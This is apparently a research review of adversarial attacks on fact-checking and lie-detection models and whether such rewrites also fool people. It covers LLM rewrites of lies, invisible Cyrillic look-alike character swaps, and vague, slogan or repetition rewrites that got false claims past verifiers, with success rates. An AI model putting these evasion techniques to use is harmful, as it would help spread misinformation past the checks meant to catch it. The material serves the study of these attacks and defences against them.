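Five people who often used language models for writing did far better, catching 92.7 per cent of the AI texts among the same articles and wrongly flagging about 4 per cent of the human ones. They then judged four more sets, including articles that the researchers had paraphrased or "humanised" to hide their origin. By majority vote, the five were wrong on only one of 300 articles. They recognised overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", and formulaic structures such as vaguely optimistic endings.

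The five experts voted as a group, however, whereas a single reader judges alone, and even these experts could fail badly individually. One caught 93.3 per cent of the paraphrased articles but none of the 30 humanised ones, because they relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Russell and colleagues used models from 2024. They also tested whole articles, which give a reader many more chances to spot a habit of style than a rewritten claim of ten or twenty words. Finally, the experts looked for text that an AI had written from scratch, but an adversarial rewrite starts from someone else's sentence and may keep much of its wording.

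Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, tested rewrites made to fool a lie-detection model rather than a fact-checker. The model labelled short personal stories as truthful or deceptive. People and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrote the stories to reverse the label while keeping the meaning. In the study's final analysis, Llama made 90.6 per cent of the deceptive stories pass as truthful, while people did so for 52.7 per cent.

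A separate group of 349 raters saw a three-sentence summary of each story with either the original or a rewrite, and rated how realistically the text followed from the summary. They found that Llama's rewrites followed from the summaries as realistically as the originals did. They rated people's rewrites lower, and the researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites from the final analysis. Llama's edits fooled the lie detector without making the text a less plausible version of the story, whereas in 2020 most attacks failed when the word swaps were stricter.

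The raters judged whether the meaning survived, not whether anyone had altered the text. Llama's rewrite of a story about breakfast with a niece ends with the hope to "create lasting memories". An experienced user of language models might recognise this as a stock phrase, but someone else would see a pleasant, slightly bland anecdote. Two simple classifiers did distinguish originals from rewrites, human and machine together, with about 80 per cent accuracy. They used measured features of the language, such as sentence count and readability, which a reader has no reason to calculate.

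### Typos, split words and look-alike characters

Single-character edits need separate treatment because some are obvious and others are invisible. Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded them from their study, reasoning that people easily detect them and a spelling checker can reverse them. Morris and colleagues are more lenient, noting that attackers choose misspellings a reader can easily correct and suggesting that a few of these may not arouse suspicion.

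Both views can be right, since a reader may notice a typo and assume the writer was in a hurry. A typo may even make a text seem more genuine. The experts in the study by Russell and colleagues knew that people make more grammatical errors than language models do, so they could treat a mistake as a sign of a human author. The non-experts believed that correct grammar pointed to a human, so the same mistake could make them suspicious.

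Readers can also see a split word, such as "Kau ai". One split may look like a copying or formatting error. Several in a short claim are less likely to look accidental and may make the claim hard to read, as inserted spaces sometimes did in the 2024 CheckThat! competition.

Some look-alike character swaps are easy to see, while others are invisible. A "1" in place of the "i" in "Kauai" is easy to see in most fonts. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in many fonts, but the computer stores it as a different character. In those fonts, readers cannot notice the swap by looking at the screen, though they might discover it by accident, for example if they search the page for "Kauai" and find no match. Readers should therefore suspect a text with invisible edits no more often than they wrongly suspect the original, and the edits should not change their belief in the claim.

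Visible errors might affect belief without raising suspicion of tampering. A reader could assume that a writer who makes typos is also careless with facts, and trust the claim less. The experiments on reviews cannot show how large this effect is, because their edits replaced whole words and no one judged whether a statement was true. To measure it, researchers would have to show the same claim with and without a typo to different readers and compare how many believe it. They would need both true and false claims, since a typo that lowered belief in both equally would not help readers tell them apart.

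### Noticing and disbelieving

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an unnatural text poses little threat because readers will suspect it. They cite an edited fake news story that refers to a "Donald Hobo". Readers would probably dismiss that story, but its absurd name gives them a reason to doubt the content as well as the wording, which an awkward synonym in an otherwise plausible claim does not.

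Their own results show that readers can notice that a text has been altered and still understand it. Participants flagged 60.33 per cent of the altered reviews and gave the correct label to 71.86 per cent. These figures add up to 132.19 per cent, so in at least 32 per cent of cases the same participant must have thought a computer had tampered with the review and still understood whether the writer liked the film. Noticing an edit therefore does not stop readers from understanding a false claim, although they may not believe it.

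To tell whether readers doubt a text's origin or its content, researchers have to ask about each. Many experiments ask only whether a text is "real or fake". Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) point out in *Can Humans Tell?* that under this question, a machine-written paraphrase of a true story counts as misinformation. Their website, JudgeGPT, shows people short news passages and gives them one slider from "machine" to "human" and another from "fake" to "legitimate". The passages include true and false news written by both machines and humans.

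The study reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people. On average, participants' placements of machine-written and human-written passages on the origin slider differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. However, about 98 per cent of the passages were machine-written. If participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 judgements concerned human text, which is too few to rule out a modest difference. The counts are also inconsistent, because the reported minimum of five passages per person would require more than 5,000 judgements.

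An earlier JudgeGPT study by the same researchers, *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), analysed 918 judgements from 154 people, who found GPT-4's passages much more human-sounding than those of any other model. This advantage disappeared in the larger study, where all six models scored near the middle of the scale, so neither result reliably shows how human a particular model sounds.

Both studies found that some people distrust nearly everything. In the earlier one, one group tended to rate passages as both machine-written and fake, while another tended to rate them as human and legitimate. A generally suspicious person may move both sliders in the same direction, so separate sliders don't guarantee separate judgements. These groups reflect each person's average ratings, so they don't show whether people disbelieve the passages they suspect are machine-written more than the others they read.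 To find that out, researchers would have to compare each person's ratings across passages.

Readers can also become more suspicious for reasons unrelated to the text. In the larger study, participants became less accurate after about 30 passages and increasingly answered "fake". Someone who saw an edited claim late in such a session might reject it because they were tired, without noticing anything wrong with it.

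Whether AI wrote a text is also becoming a less useful clue to its truth, because AI now writes many accurate texts, including many of the helpful Community Notes on X. A reader who dismissed everything that sounded like AI might reject some rewritten falsehoods but would also reject many corrections.

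## Do edits aimed at a model also mislead people?

Attackers usually design edits to fool a model, and researchers usually test them on a model. The same edit might make a claim more or less believable to a reader, or have no effect. The effect may depend largely on target alignment, the match between the judge the attacker had in mind and the judge who sees the edit. To measure the effect of target alignment, researchers have to write some edits for people and others for a model, then test both kinds on people and on the model. The clearest experiment of this sort used personal stories and lie detectors instead of factual claims and fact-checkers.

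### Lies rewritten for two audiences

In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used 505 stories about events in people's lives. In 243 of them, people described something that had happened to them in the previous six months. For the other 262, people saw only a short summary of someone else's experience and invented a story around it. A language model then rewrote only the invented stories to make them seem truthful.

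Study 2 tested target alignment by having GPT-4o rewrite each lie twice, once for people and once for a classifier. The researchers told GPT-4o that people would judge each story by its detail and that the classifier relied heavily on certain words, such as "ago", "year" and "recent". This classifier only counts words and short phrases and uses no evidence, so it is far simpler than a modern verifier.

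Each of 302 participants then rated ten stories for detail, from 0 to 10. Cohen's d expresses how well their ratings separated truths from lies:

d = (average rating of truths − average rating of lies) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

The value of d is 0 if truths and lies get the same average rating, and negative if lies get a higher one. When GPT-4o had tailored the lies to fool the classifier, truths averaged 7.07 and lies 6.53, with a standard deviation of about 1.49, so d = 0.54 ÷ 1.49 = 0.36. This difference is modest, since a randomly chosen truth would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie about 61 per cent of the time.

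| Lies rewritten to fool | People's ratings (d; 0 = no difference) | Classifier's accuracy (50% = guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.04 | 63% |
| The classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

On the unedited stories in Study 1, d was 0.30 for people who rated detail, and the classifier's accuracy was 64 per cent. Each kind of rewrite therefore reduced its target, either people or the classifier, to chance and left the other about as accurate as before. This is probably because an extra "ago" does not make a story noticeably more detailed, and extra description may not contain the words that the classifier counts.

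The fall to 51 per cent overstates how well the attack on the classifier worked. The classifier caught 80 per cent of the unedited lies and still caught 55 per cent of the lies edited to fool it. Its overall accuracy fell to about chance because it also recognised only 46 per cent of the truthful stories. If no rewrite corrected an earlier mistake, the attack succeeded on about 31 per cent of the lies the classifier had originally caught.

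### Detail is not belief

Kleinberg and colleagues asked participants in Study 2 how detailed the stories were, but not whether they believed them. They chose detail because earlier research had found that untrained people separate truths from lies with 65 to 70 per cent accuracy when they judge detail, but with 50 to 52 per cent when they judge honesty directly. GPT-4o's instructions included the rule of judging by detail, and it wrote to satisfy that rule. The result of −0.04 therefore shows that a language model can make lies look as detailed as real memories. The result of 0.36 shows that the lies aimed at the classifier looked less detailed than the truths, but a reader might still have believed them.

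Length may explain part of the result, since a longer story has room for more detail. Lies aimed at the classifier averaged 215 words, lies aimed at people 242, and the truthful stories about 360. (The truthful stories averaged 311 words in Study 1, although nobody had edited them, so the published lengths may contain an error.) Readers may have rated the classifier-aimed lies lower because GPT-4o had shortened them. If so, a longer rewrite aimed at the same classifier might have done better with people.

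The truthful stories, which nobody had changed, also received different ratings in the two conditions, averaging 7.07 beside lies aimed at the classifier and 6.87 beside lies aimed at people. The gap between truths and lies differed by 0.60 points between the conditions, and 0.20 of that came from the truthful stories, so the ratings of the lies account for only about two-thirds of the apparent effect. The difference in the truthful stories' ratings may be chance, or a truthful story may seem less detailed next to a very detailed lie.

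The estimate of −0.04 is also imprecise. The published 99 per cent confidence interval, −0.20 to 0.27, is not centred on −0.04, so the signs are probably reversed, which would make the correct range −0.27 to 0.20. At a d of 0.20, people would have kept two-thirds of the ability they showed on unedited stories.

### Rewrites with no particular model in mind

Study 1 comes closer to measuring belief. Some of its 981 participants rated how truthful each story was, again from 0 to 10. They could not tell truths from lies even before editing, with average ratings of 6.00 for truths and 6.13 for lies (d = −0.07). The paper's abstract presents this −0.07 as a result of the attack, but it comes from the unedited stories.

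GPT-4-turbo then rewrote the lies to seem truthful to people, without advice on how to do so. Readers now rated the lies as more truthful than the truths, with averages of 6.34 and 5.88 (d = −0.25, 99 per cent interval from −0.48 to −0.02). The lies' average rose by only 0.21 points, while the average for the unedited truths fell by 0.12.

Rewriting also polished the prose. In one lie, "me and me wife rented a log cabin" became "rented a charming log cabin". Participants were therefore comparing polished lies with unpolished truths. To find out whether the rewriting made lies in particular more credible, the researchers would have had to polish the truthful stories too.

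These rewrites were meant to fool people, but they also made one of the models worse at detecting lies. FLAN-T5, a small language model that Kleinberg and colleagues had trained for this task, caught 80 per cent of the unedited lies but only 65 per cent of the rewritten ones. The word-counting classifier caught about as many as before. An edit can therefore fool some readers or models that the attacker did not target.

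No participant in either study rated the truthfulness of lies aimed at the classifier. Such ratings would come closest to testing an attack on a fact-checker, in which someone designs a text to fool a model and an ordinary reader then decides whether to believe it.

The experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, described earlier, also suggests that a rewrite can fool a model without being aimed at it. They used the same collection of stories and a stronger classifier. When Llama 3.3 paraphrased the lies without being told to deceive, 35.4 per cent of them passed as truthful. When it rewrote them to sound true, 53.8 per cent passed at the first attempt. Pfründer and colleagues had selected stories about which the classifier was very confident, and that confidence might have fallen somewhat after any change, so paraphrasing may not explain all of the 35.4 per cent.

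Llama rarely succeeded in the other direction, making only 4.2 per cent of truthful stories pass as lies, compared with 52.2 per cent for human attackers. Whatever its goal, Llama gave stories more of the features that psychologists associate with truthful accounts, such as sensory and contextual detail. Human attackers added these features to lies and removed them from truths. This suggests that the classifier tended to label ordinary AI prose as truthful, but no reader in the experiment judged whether any story was true. The human rewrites might sway readers more than Llama's, since the attackers deliberately used cues that people may also rely on, but Pfründer and colleagues leave attacks on human judges to future research.

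### Rewritten false news

Political misinformation is closer to what a fact-checker sees. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) had ChatGPT either paraphrase false news from PolitiFact or rewrite it to be more convincing, keeping the content the same in both cases. Ten crowdworkers then labelled each item factual or nonfactual based on their own impressions.

| Version | Identified as false by people | Identified as false by GPT-4 |
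|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Paraphrase | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| More convincing rewrite | 24.2% | 34.8% |

The crowdworkers accepted 59.3 per cent of the originals and 75.8 per cent of the convincing rewrites. Nine of the ten did worse on the convincing rewrites than on the originals. Only six did worse on the paraphrases, and the average barely changed, so rewording alone was not enough to make false news more believable.

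GPT-4 judged the articles without searching for evidence, and its results fell in the same order. The rewrites were not aimed at any particular judge, and they worked on both people and GPT-4. However, the pattern did not hold for celebrity news, where GPT-4 identified only 3.8 per cent of false stories in their original form and 5.3 per cent after the convincing rewrite.

The human results have several weaknesses. None of the AI-written articles were true, so the experiment cannot show whether the crowdworkers became worse at telling true from false or would have believed anything in a calm, professional style. They saw 100 originals but only 50 of each kind of rewrite, which may not have come from the same articles. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because the experiment used ten people and an early version of ChatGPT.

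Other experiments conflict on whether AI-written falsehoods mislead people more than human-written ones. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which falsehoods written by GPT fooled readers slightly more often than those written by people. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024), however, readers rated AI-generated fake news as about 20 per cent less accurate than fake news by human writers. One explanation it offers is that Spitale and colleagues used social media posts, where a human writer's grammatical errors can make a false post look suspicious, while news rarely has such errors. If that is right, a fluent rewrite helps a clumsy falsehood more than a well-written one, and the rough stories that Kleinberg and colleagues used had much room for improvement.

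Neither experiment replicates Chen and Shu's, because each compares different texts rather than two wordings of the same falsehood. A replication would rewrite true articles as well as false ones.

*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) cites research in which fake news detectors caught AI-written falsehoods more easily than human-written ones because of the AI writing style. An AI rewrite might therefore convince more readers but still be caught by such a detector.

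### Do people and models respond to the same cues?

To find out whether an edit that fools a model also misleads people, researchers have to compare human and model judgements text by text, because similar average accuracy can come from different mistakes. In *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2024), people and language models both identified about 60 per cent of fake stories written by AI, though the models were much better at recognising real ones. The matching 60 per cent does not show that the same stories fooled both.

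*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models with people, using arguments from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Eight models took the role of the original poster and judged whether each reply would succeed. Their agreement with the real posters was slight, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178. GPT-5.5, the most recent OpenAI model in the test, scored highest. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so an edit that exploits one model's preferences may be more likely to work on another model than on a reader.

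People and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links, but they differed on subtler features. Replies that introduced new vocabulary were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. Assertive wording made replies more persuasive to people and had no clear effect on the models. An attacker who tuned a text to the models might therefore keep close to the original wording, making the text less appealing to readers.

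People disagree with each other too, so low agreement with a model does not always mean that the model differs from people in general. Only one person per post decided whether a reply had worked, and another person might also have predicted that decision poorly. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) asked two law graduates which legal argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge, and they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. The AI judges still differed consistently from both graduates, because they always found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive and neither graduate ranked them last. Both experiments tested whether an argument persuades, so they offer only indirect evidence about how people or models judge whether a factual claim is true.

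### Images that fool networks and people

Tests of whether attacks on models also mislead people have been more thorough for images than for text. In a typical image attack, software changes many pixels slightly, so that a neural network labels a cat as a dog while people still see a cat. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether these changes affect people who see an image only briefly. They designed their edits to fool ten networks at once, blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye, and showed the images to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds.

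The control was the same pattern of pixel changes turned upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but hardly affects neural networks. People made more mistakes with the real attack than with this control. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane. When the researchers had edited the aeroplane towards "dog", people chose "dog" more often than chance. The edits therefore pushed people towards the intended answer rather than only making the picture harder to see. People with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object.

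Later research found a weaker effect without time pressure. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two edited versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. With the smallest edits, people chose the version the attack favoured 52 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A network not used to design the edits chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. People rarely misidentified the object. The paper also reports the extra errors under brief viewing as 4 to 9 percentage points, but the numbers of participants match those from 2018 exactly, so this is probably the original experiment and not a replication.

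The apparent agreement between people and networks also depends on the test. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give a fooling image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) controlled the choice of images and answers more tightly, and agreement fell almost to chance. It concluded that people had been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Some edits fool people because they change what the picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) found that images that defeat the best networks often mislead people too, so the label used for scoring no longer matches what a person sees. Changing 1990 to 1991 in a claim about a bridge can likewise make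 the claim's original label wrong.

Training a network to resist attacks does not make it judge images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, created 1,008 images that two attack-resistant networks labelled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks used to create the images each matched people's choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 per cent). The average had to be 50 per cent, because one network in each pair always matched the person's choice and the other did not. A fairer comparison uses 17 other networks that had no role in creating the images. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

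Visible edits can transfer to people much more strongly. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of products, houses, hotels and job candidates until AI models preferred them, for example by adding warmer lighting or formal clothes. In two experiments with 154 participants altogether, people comparing pairs of versions chose the originals about 30 per cent of the time and the final edited versions 62 to 68 per cent of the time. The edits had changed things that people also care about, which tiny changes to pixels rarely do. But the participants were stating a preference, so there was no correct answer.

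### From stories and images to factual claims

A fluent rewrite of a claim resembles the better-lit hotel room more than the altered pixels. Software can change a pixel by an amount too small to notice, but almost every edit to a claim, apart from swapping in look-alike characters, changes what the reader reads. A text edit can therefore sway people more easily than a pixel edit can, but it can also more easily change the statement they are judging.

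People's judgments also determine the correct label for an image, since a picture counts as a cat if everyone who looks carefully sees a cat. But a claim's truth doesn't depend on what readers think, and they may not know whether it is true. In Study 1, readers had no time limit and still could not tell unedited lies from truths. Extra time helps someone who has mistaken a spider for a snake, but it does little for someone reading about an unfamiliar senator unless they use it to look up the facts.

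Edits may also be more likely to mislead people when they target more models. Elsayed and colleagues designed edits against ten networks, and in an informal demonstration, an edited picture of a cat looked less like a dog to people when the edit targeted fewer networks. An edit that fools ten models probably exploits something they have in common, which is more likely to affect people as well. The rewrites in Study 2 exploited a single classifier's reliance on word counts, so their failure to mislead people is weak evidence about whether an edit that fools many strong verifiers would mislead people.

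Readers know enough to reject some false claims however an attacker words them. Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021), in *Fool Me Twice*, point out that FEVER contains claims such as "Tipper Gore was created in 1048" and "Toy Story is incapable of being a film." An edit that makes a verifier accept one of these claims counts as a success by the usual measure, but few readers would believe the claim. The experiments on life stories used plausible claims, such as a stranger's holiday in Italy, so they may overstate how easily a rewritten FEVER claim would mislead people. They may be a better guide to plausible rumours that readers can't check.

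To get more plausible claims, Eisenschlos and colleagues turned the writing into a game. Google employees wrote true and false claims based on Wikipedia pages and earned points when other players found them difficult. Those players saw two claims, had to pick the false one before time ran out, and could give up points to see evidence. About 80 per cent of their votes were correct, so people who could get evidence usually identified the false claim, even when it was written to fool them. The game had no plainly worded version of each claim for comparison, so we cannot tell from this figure how much the writers' efforts made the claims harder to judge.

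The game also showed writers which words helped a search system find the evidence, so they could avoid those words. A writer could make a claim harder for both the software and the reader. Kleinberg and colleagues kept these two aims apart to compare them, but a real attacker can pursue both.

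## Do vague and rhetorical rewrites make a false claim more believable?

Propagandists used slogans, appeals to patriotism and deliberate vagueness to sway people long before fact-checking models existed. If these techniques also fool a verifier, an attacker can mislead both the software and the reader with a single rewrite. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues tested how such rewrites affect verifiers. Neither their main experiments nor their appendices measure whether readers believe the rewrites, and the team does not appear to have published a reader study since. Psychologists have tested some related techniques on people, but they used trivia statements and news headlines, so comparing their results with the verifIers' results requires inferences across different texts.

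### Which techniques keep the claim intact

Leite and colleagues took 23 techniques from a catalogue of persuasion in online news and had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite each claim using each technique separately. The claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a similar collection whose claims are about three times as long and come with more evidence, some of it in tables. They left out undecided claims, so every original claim was labelled true or false.

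A persuasive rewrite can easily turn a factual claim into an opinion, so the researchers had 690 rewrites checked, 30 for each technique. An annotator saw the rewrite and the correct evidence, but not the original claim, and labelled the rewrite true, false or impossible to settle. A technique stayed in the study only if more than 80 per cent of its rewrites kept the original label, and eight failed. Appeals to fear kept the label least often, in only 2 of 30 rewrites, and exaggeration or minimisation kept it in 11. Nearly all the other rewrites in these two groups had become impossible to settle from the evidence. The eight failed techniques might still sway people, but the main experiments exclude them.

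Among the 15 remaining techniques, 406 of 450 rewrites kept the label, 37 became impossible to settle and 7 switched between true and false. Keeping the label is a weaker test than valid success, because a rewrite can stay false while losing part of the original statement. For example, one FEVEROUS claim gives the incubation time of the Malaysian plover's eggs as 50 days, when the true figure is about 30. The vague rewrite replaces the bird's name with "the species" and the 50 days with "approximately one and a half months". It is still false of the plover, and the verifier wrongly accepted it, but a reader who sees only the rewrite cannot tell which bird it describes.

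Another published example of a successful attack appears to depend on a wrong label in FEVER. The claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record is labeled false in the dataset. The rewrite says that "true fans of American music must recognize" the album as her third major-label record, and the verifier accepted it. But the evidence printed beside the example also describes the album that way, so the verifier was right.

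### A random technique and the worst case

The three verifiers were RoBERTa, a classifier from 2019, and two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. All are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Leite and colleagues measured each verifier's accuracy when the attacker chose a technique at random. They also measured it in the worst case, where the attacker can query the verifier and picks, for each claim, the rewrite that pushes the verifier furthest towards the wrong verdict. The table shows accuracy when the verifiers had the correct evidence.

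| Dataset | Verifier | Original claims | Random technique | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | RoBERTa | 94.3% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| FEVER | Llama-3-8B | 90.3% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| FEVER | Mistral-7B | 91.4% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| FEVEROUS | RoBERTa | 89.4% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| FEVEROUS | Llama-3-8B | 85.0% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| FEVEROUS | Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

Without evidence, the verifiers had to guess from the wording of the claim. They were right on 81 to 84 per cent of the original FEVER claims and 62 to 65 per cent of the original FEVEROUS claims. Rewriting claims with a randomly chosen technique lowered accuracy to 62 to 68 per cent on FEVER and 52 to 58 per cent on FEVEROUS. In the worst case, accuracy was below 5 per cent on both datasets.

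Most of the lost accuracy came from true claims. When RoBERTa had the correct evidence, a random technique made it accept only 7.0 per cent of false FEVER claims but reject 39.2 per cent of true ones. On FEVEROUS the figures were 3.9 and 44.9 per cent. This is probably because the rewrites add things the evidence does not mention. If a true claim is rewritten to say that "Everyone is celebrating" a fact, the evidence may confirm the fact but not the celebration, and these verifiers had no "undecided" label for such cases.

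In the worst case, 75.9 per cent of false FEVER claims got past RoBERTa even though it was given the evidence. This figure depends heavily on the attacker having 15 attempts at each claim. If each technique had worked independently at its published rate, at least one would have succeeded on about 74 per cent of the claims. For FEVEROUS, the same calculation gives 57 per cent, but the actual figure was 43.4 per cent, so the techniques tended to succeed on the same claims there. A reader who sees only one rewrite is closer to the random case.

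The techniques also differed widely. The next table gives the share of false claims that RoBERTa judged correctly before the rewrite but accepted as true after it.

| Technique | FEVER, no evidence | FEVER, correct evidence | FEVEROUS, no evidence | FEVEROUS, correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 73% | 38% | 65% | 15% |
| Repeated words | 33% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Slogan | 74% | 7% | 66% | 18% |
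| Appeal to authority | 35% | 7% | 40% | 4% |
| Appeal to popularity | 30% | 5% | 45% | 6% |
| Loaded language | 27% | 4% | 31% | 3% |

### Vague wording

Vagueness makes it harder for the evidence to contradict a claim. In one FEVER claim, the ending of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* is unrelated to Thanksgiving, but according to the evidence, the story ends with a Thanksgiving dinner. The rewrite uses the phrase "a nuanced disconnect from the holiday season", which no longer clashes with the word "Thanksgiving". Vagueness also makes the evidence harder to find. The share of the correct evidence among the top five results fell by 54 points with a keyword search and by 44 with a search that matches meaning. A complete system, which must search for its own evidence, would therefore often lack the evidence that RoBERTa had when 38 per cent of the vague false claims passed.

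Some of these verdicts may be correct because the rewrites had become too vague to be false. The annotator judged that 28 of the 30 vague rewrites kept their label and that the other two were impossible to settle. If the same share holds for false FEVER claims, and every unsettled rewrite fooled the verifier, such rewrites would explain less than a fifth of the successes. However, with a sample of only 30, the true share of rewrites that keep their label could be between about 79 and 98 per cent.

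The best-known result in people suggests the opposite. In 2010, the psychologists Hansen and Wänke reported that concrete wording makes statements seem truer. They gave 46 students in Switzerland 52 trivia statements that few people would know to be true or false, some in a concrete version and some in an abstract one. For example, "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" was concrete because "wrote" describes an action, while the abstract version said that the play "is by the poet C. Dickens". Both are false, because Lessing wrote the play. The students rated the concrete statements as more likely to be true, with an effect size (dz) of 0.48. dz is the average difference between each person's ratings of the two kinds of statement, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

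The finding has not replicated well. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with about five times as many people, using translations that one of the original researchers had checked. They published their plan in advance and left out any statement whose answer a participant claimed to know.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Effect of concrete wording (dz) | 95% confidence interval |
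|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wänke, first experiment | 46 | 0.48 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Henderson and colleagues, in person | 246 | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Henderson and colleagues, online | 220 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |

In both new experiments, the average ratings of concrete and abstract statements differed by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The results rule out an effect as large as the original estimate, but not a small one. FORRT's *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication on record and classifies it as failed.

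Even a successful replication would provide little evidence about vague rewrites. "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River" and "The Roe River is a tributary of the Missouri River" use different verbs but state the same fact. The rewrite about the plover, however, removes the bird's name and makes the number less exact. That could make the sentence duller and less convincing, but it could also make it easier to accept, because a claim that covers more possibilities is more likely to be true. Someone who doubts that a bridge opened in 1990 may agree that it opened "around 1990", which would be true if it opened in 1991.

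Vague wording therefore probably affects the verifier much more than the reader. This is an inference from RoBERTa's verdicts on FEVER claims and people's ratings of trivia. No experiment described here showed readers both a specific false claim and its vague rewrite.

### Repetition

Seeing a claim more than once tends to make it seem truer to people, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements and later rate the truth of a second list, which mixes some of those statements with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 such studies, with 31,184 participants, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the average effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30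 to 0.44). For news headlines it was only 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34).

The usual explanation is that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that a claim can be easy to process because it is coherent, familiar or shown in a colour that stands out from the background. People notice the ease but not where it comes from. The ease is also relative to other statements. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites research in which the effect appeared reliably only when people saw easy and difficult statements together.

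Leite and colleagues use "repetition" in a different sense. Their rewrites repeat words within a single sentence, such as "The Hunger Games, The Hunger Games, The Hunger Games–are series of three films." There are four films according to the evidence, but the reader sees the false number only once, and repeating the title does not make that number familiar. The sentence also looks like a mistake, so it may well be harder to read than the original. When RoBERTa was given the correct evidence, 25 per cent of the false FEVER claims in this style got past it. The two bodies of evidence again concern different texts, but I think they suggest that repeated words mainly fool the model.

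An attacker who posts several rewrites of the same claim could expose readers to it repeatedly. Repetition can increase belief even when the wording changes. When the later statement kept only the gist of the earlier one, the average effect size was 0.63 (0.35 to 0.91), not significantly different from 0.36 for exact repeats. Only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from such cases, so the higher figure may not be reliable. Still, it suggests that readers could come to believe a claim partly because they have seen it in many forms, while each form gives the verifier another chance to fail. An experiment that shows each reader one rewrite would miss this effect, because it would come from the campaign as a whole. The effect would probably be weaker for absurd claims, since Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements.

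### Slogans and rhyme

Slogans were the most effective technique against RoBERTa when it had no evidence, at 74 per cent on FEVER. This fell to 7 per cent when the model was given the correct evidence. Leite and colleagues suggest that slogans can seem more credible because they resemble headlines, but they did not test this on people.

The theory about ease of reading gives some support to the idea that rhetorical rewrites make a false claim more believable. A short, catchy sentence takes little effort to read, and a rhyme might make it even easier to take in and remember. The slogan "Nottingham Forest F.C.: Rooted in Lincolnshire, Shining in Every Corner!" states its falsehood briefly and clearly (the club is in Nottingham). But neither this slogan nor the other one in the paper's examples rhymes, so the results for slogans don't show how rhyme affects a verifier.

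Vague and rhetorical rewrites could also make a false claim less believable. Ye and colleagues suggest that the format of social media content may put readers on their guard, which could explain why repetition had a smaller effect on headlines than on trivia. A football club's address followed by an exclamation mark may sound like advertising. Rewriting a claim as a slogan also shortens it by about nine words or word fragments on average, partly by leaving out information. For example, the false claim that Steven Horsford retired as majority leader of the Nevada Senate became "Step aside for a new era: Horsford Hands the Baton in 2009!" He actually took up the post that year, but a reader who has never heard of him would learn almost nothing false from the slogan.

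Slogans could mislead both fact-checking models and people if they keep the whole false statement. The effect on models that are given evidence is modest. A general theory, supported by experiments on trivia, predicts an effect on people, but nobody has tested this with these slogans.

### Authority and popularity

Adding an appeal to authority got 7 per cent of false FEVER claims and 4 per cent of false FEVEROUS claims past RoBERTa when RoBERTa had evidence. These rewrites were a mild version of the technique, because the language model writing them was not supposed to add new names. It could mention experts in general, but not attribute the claim to a particular hospital or university that readers trust.

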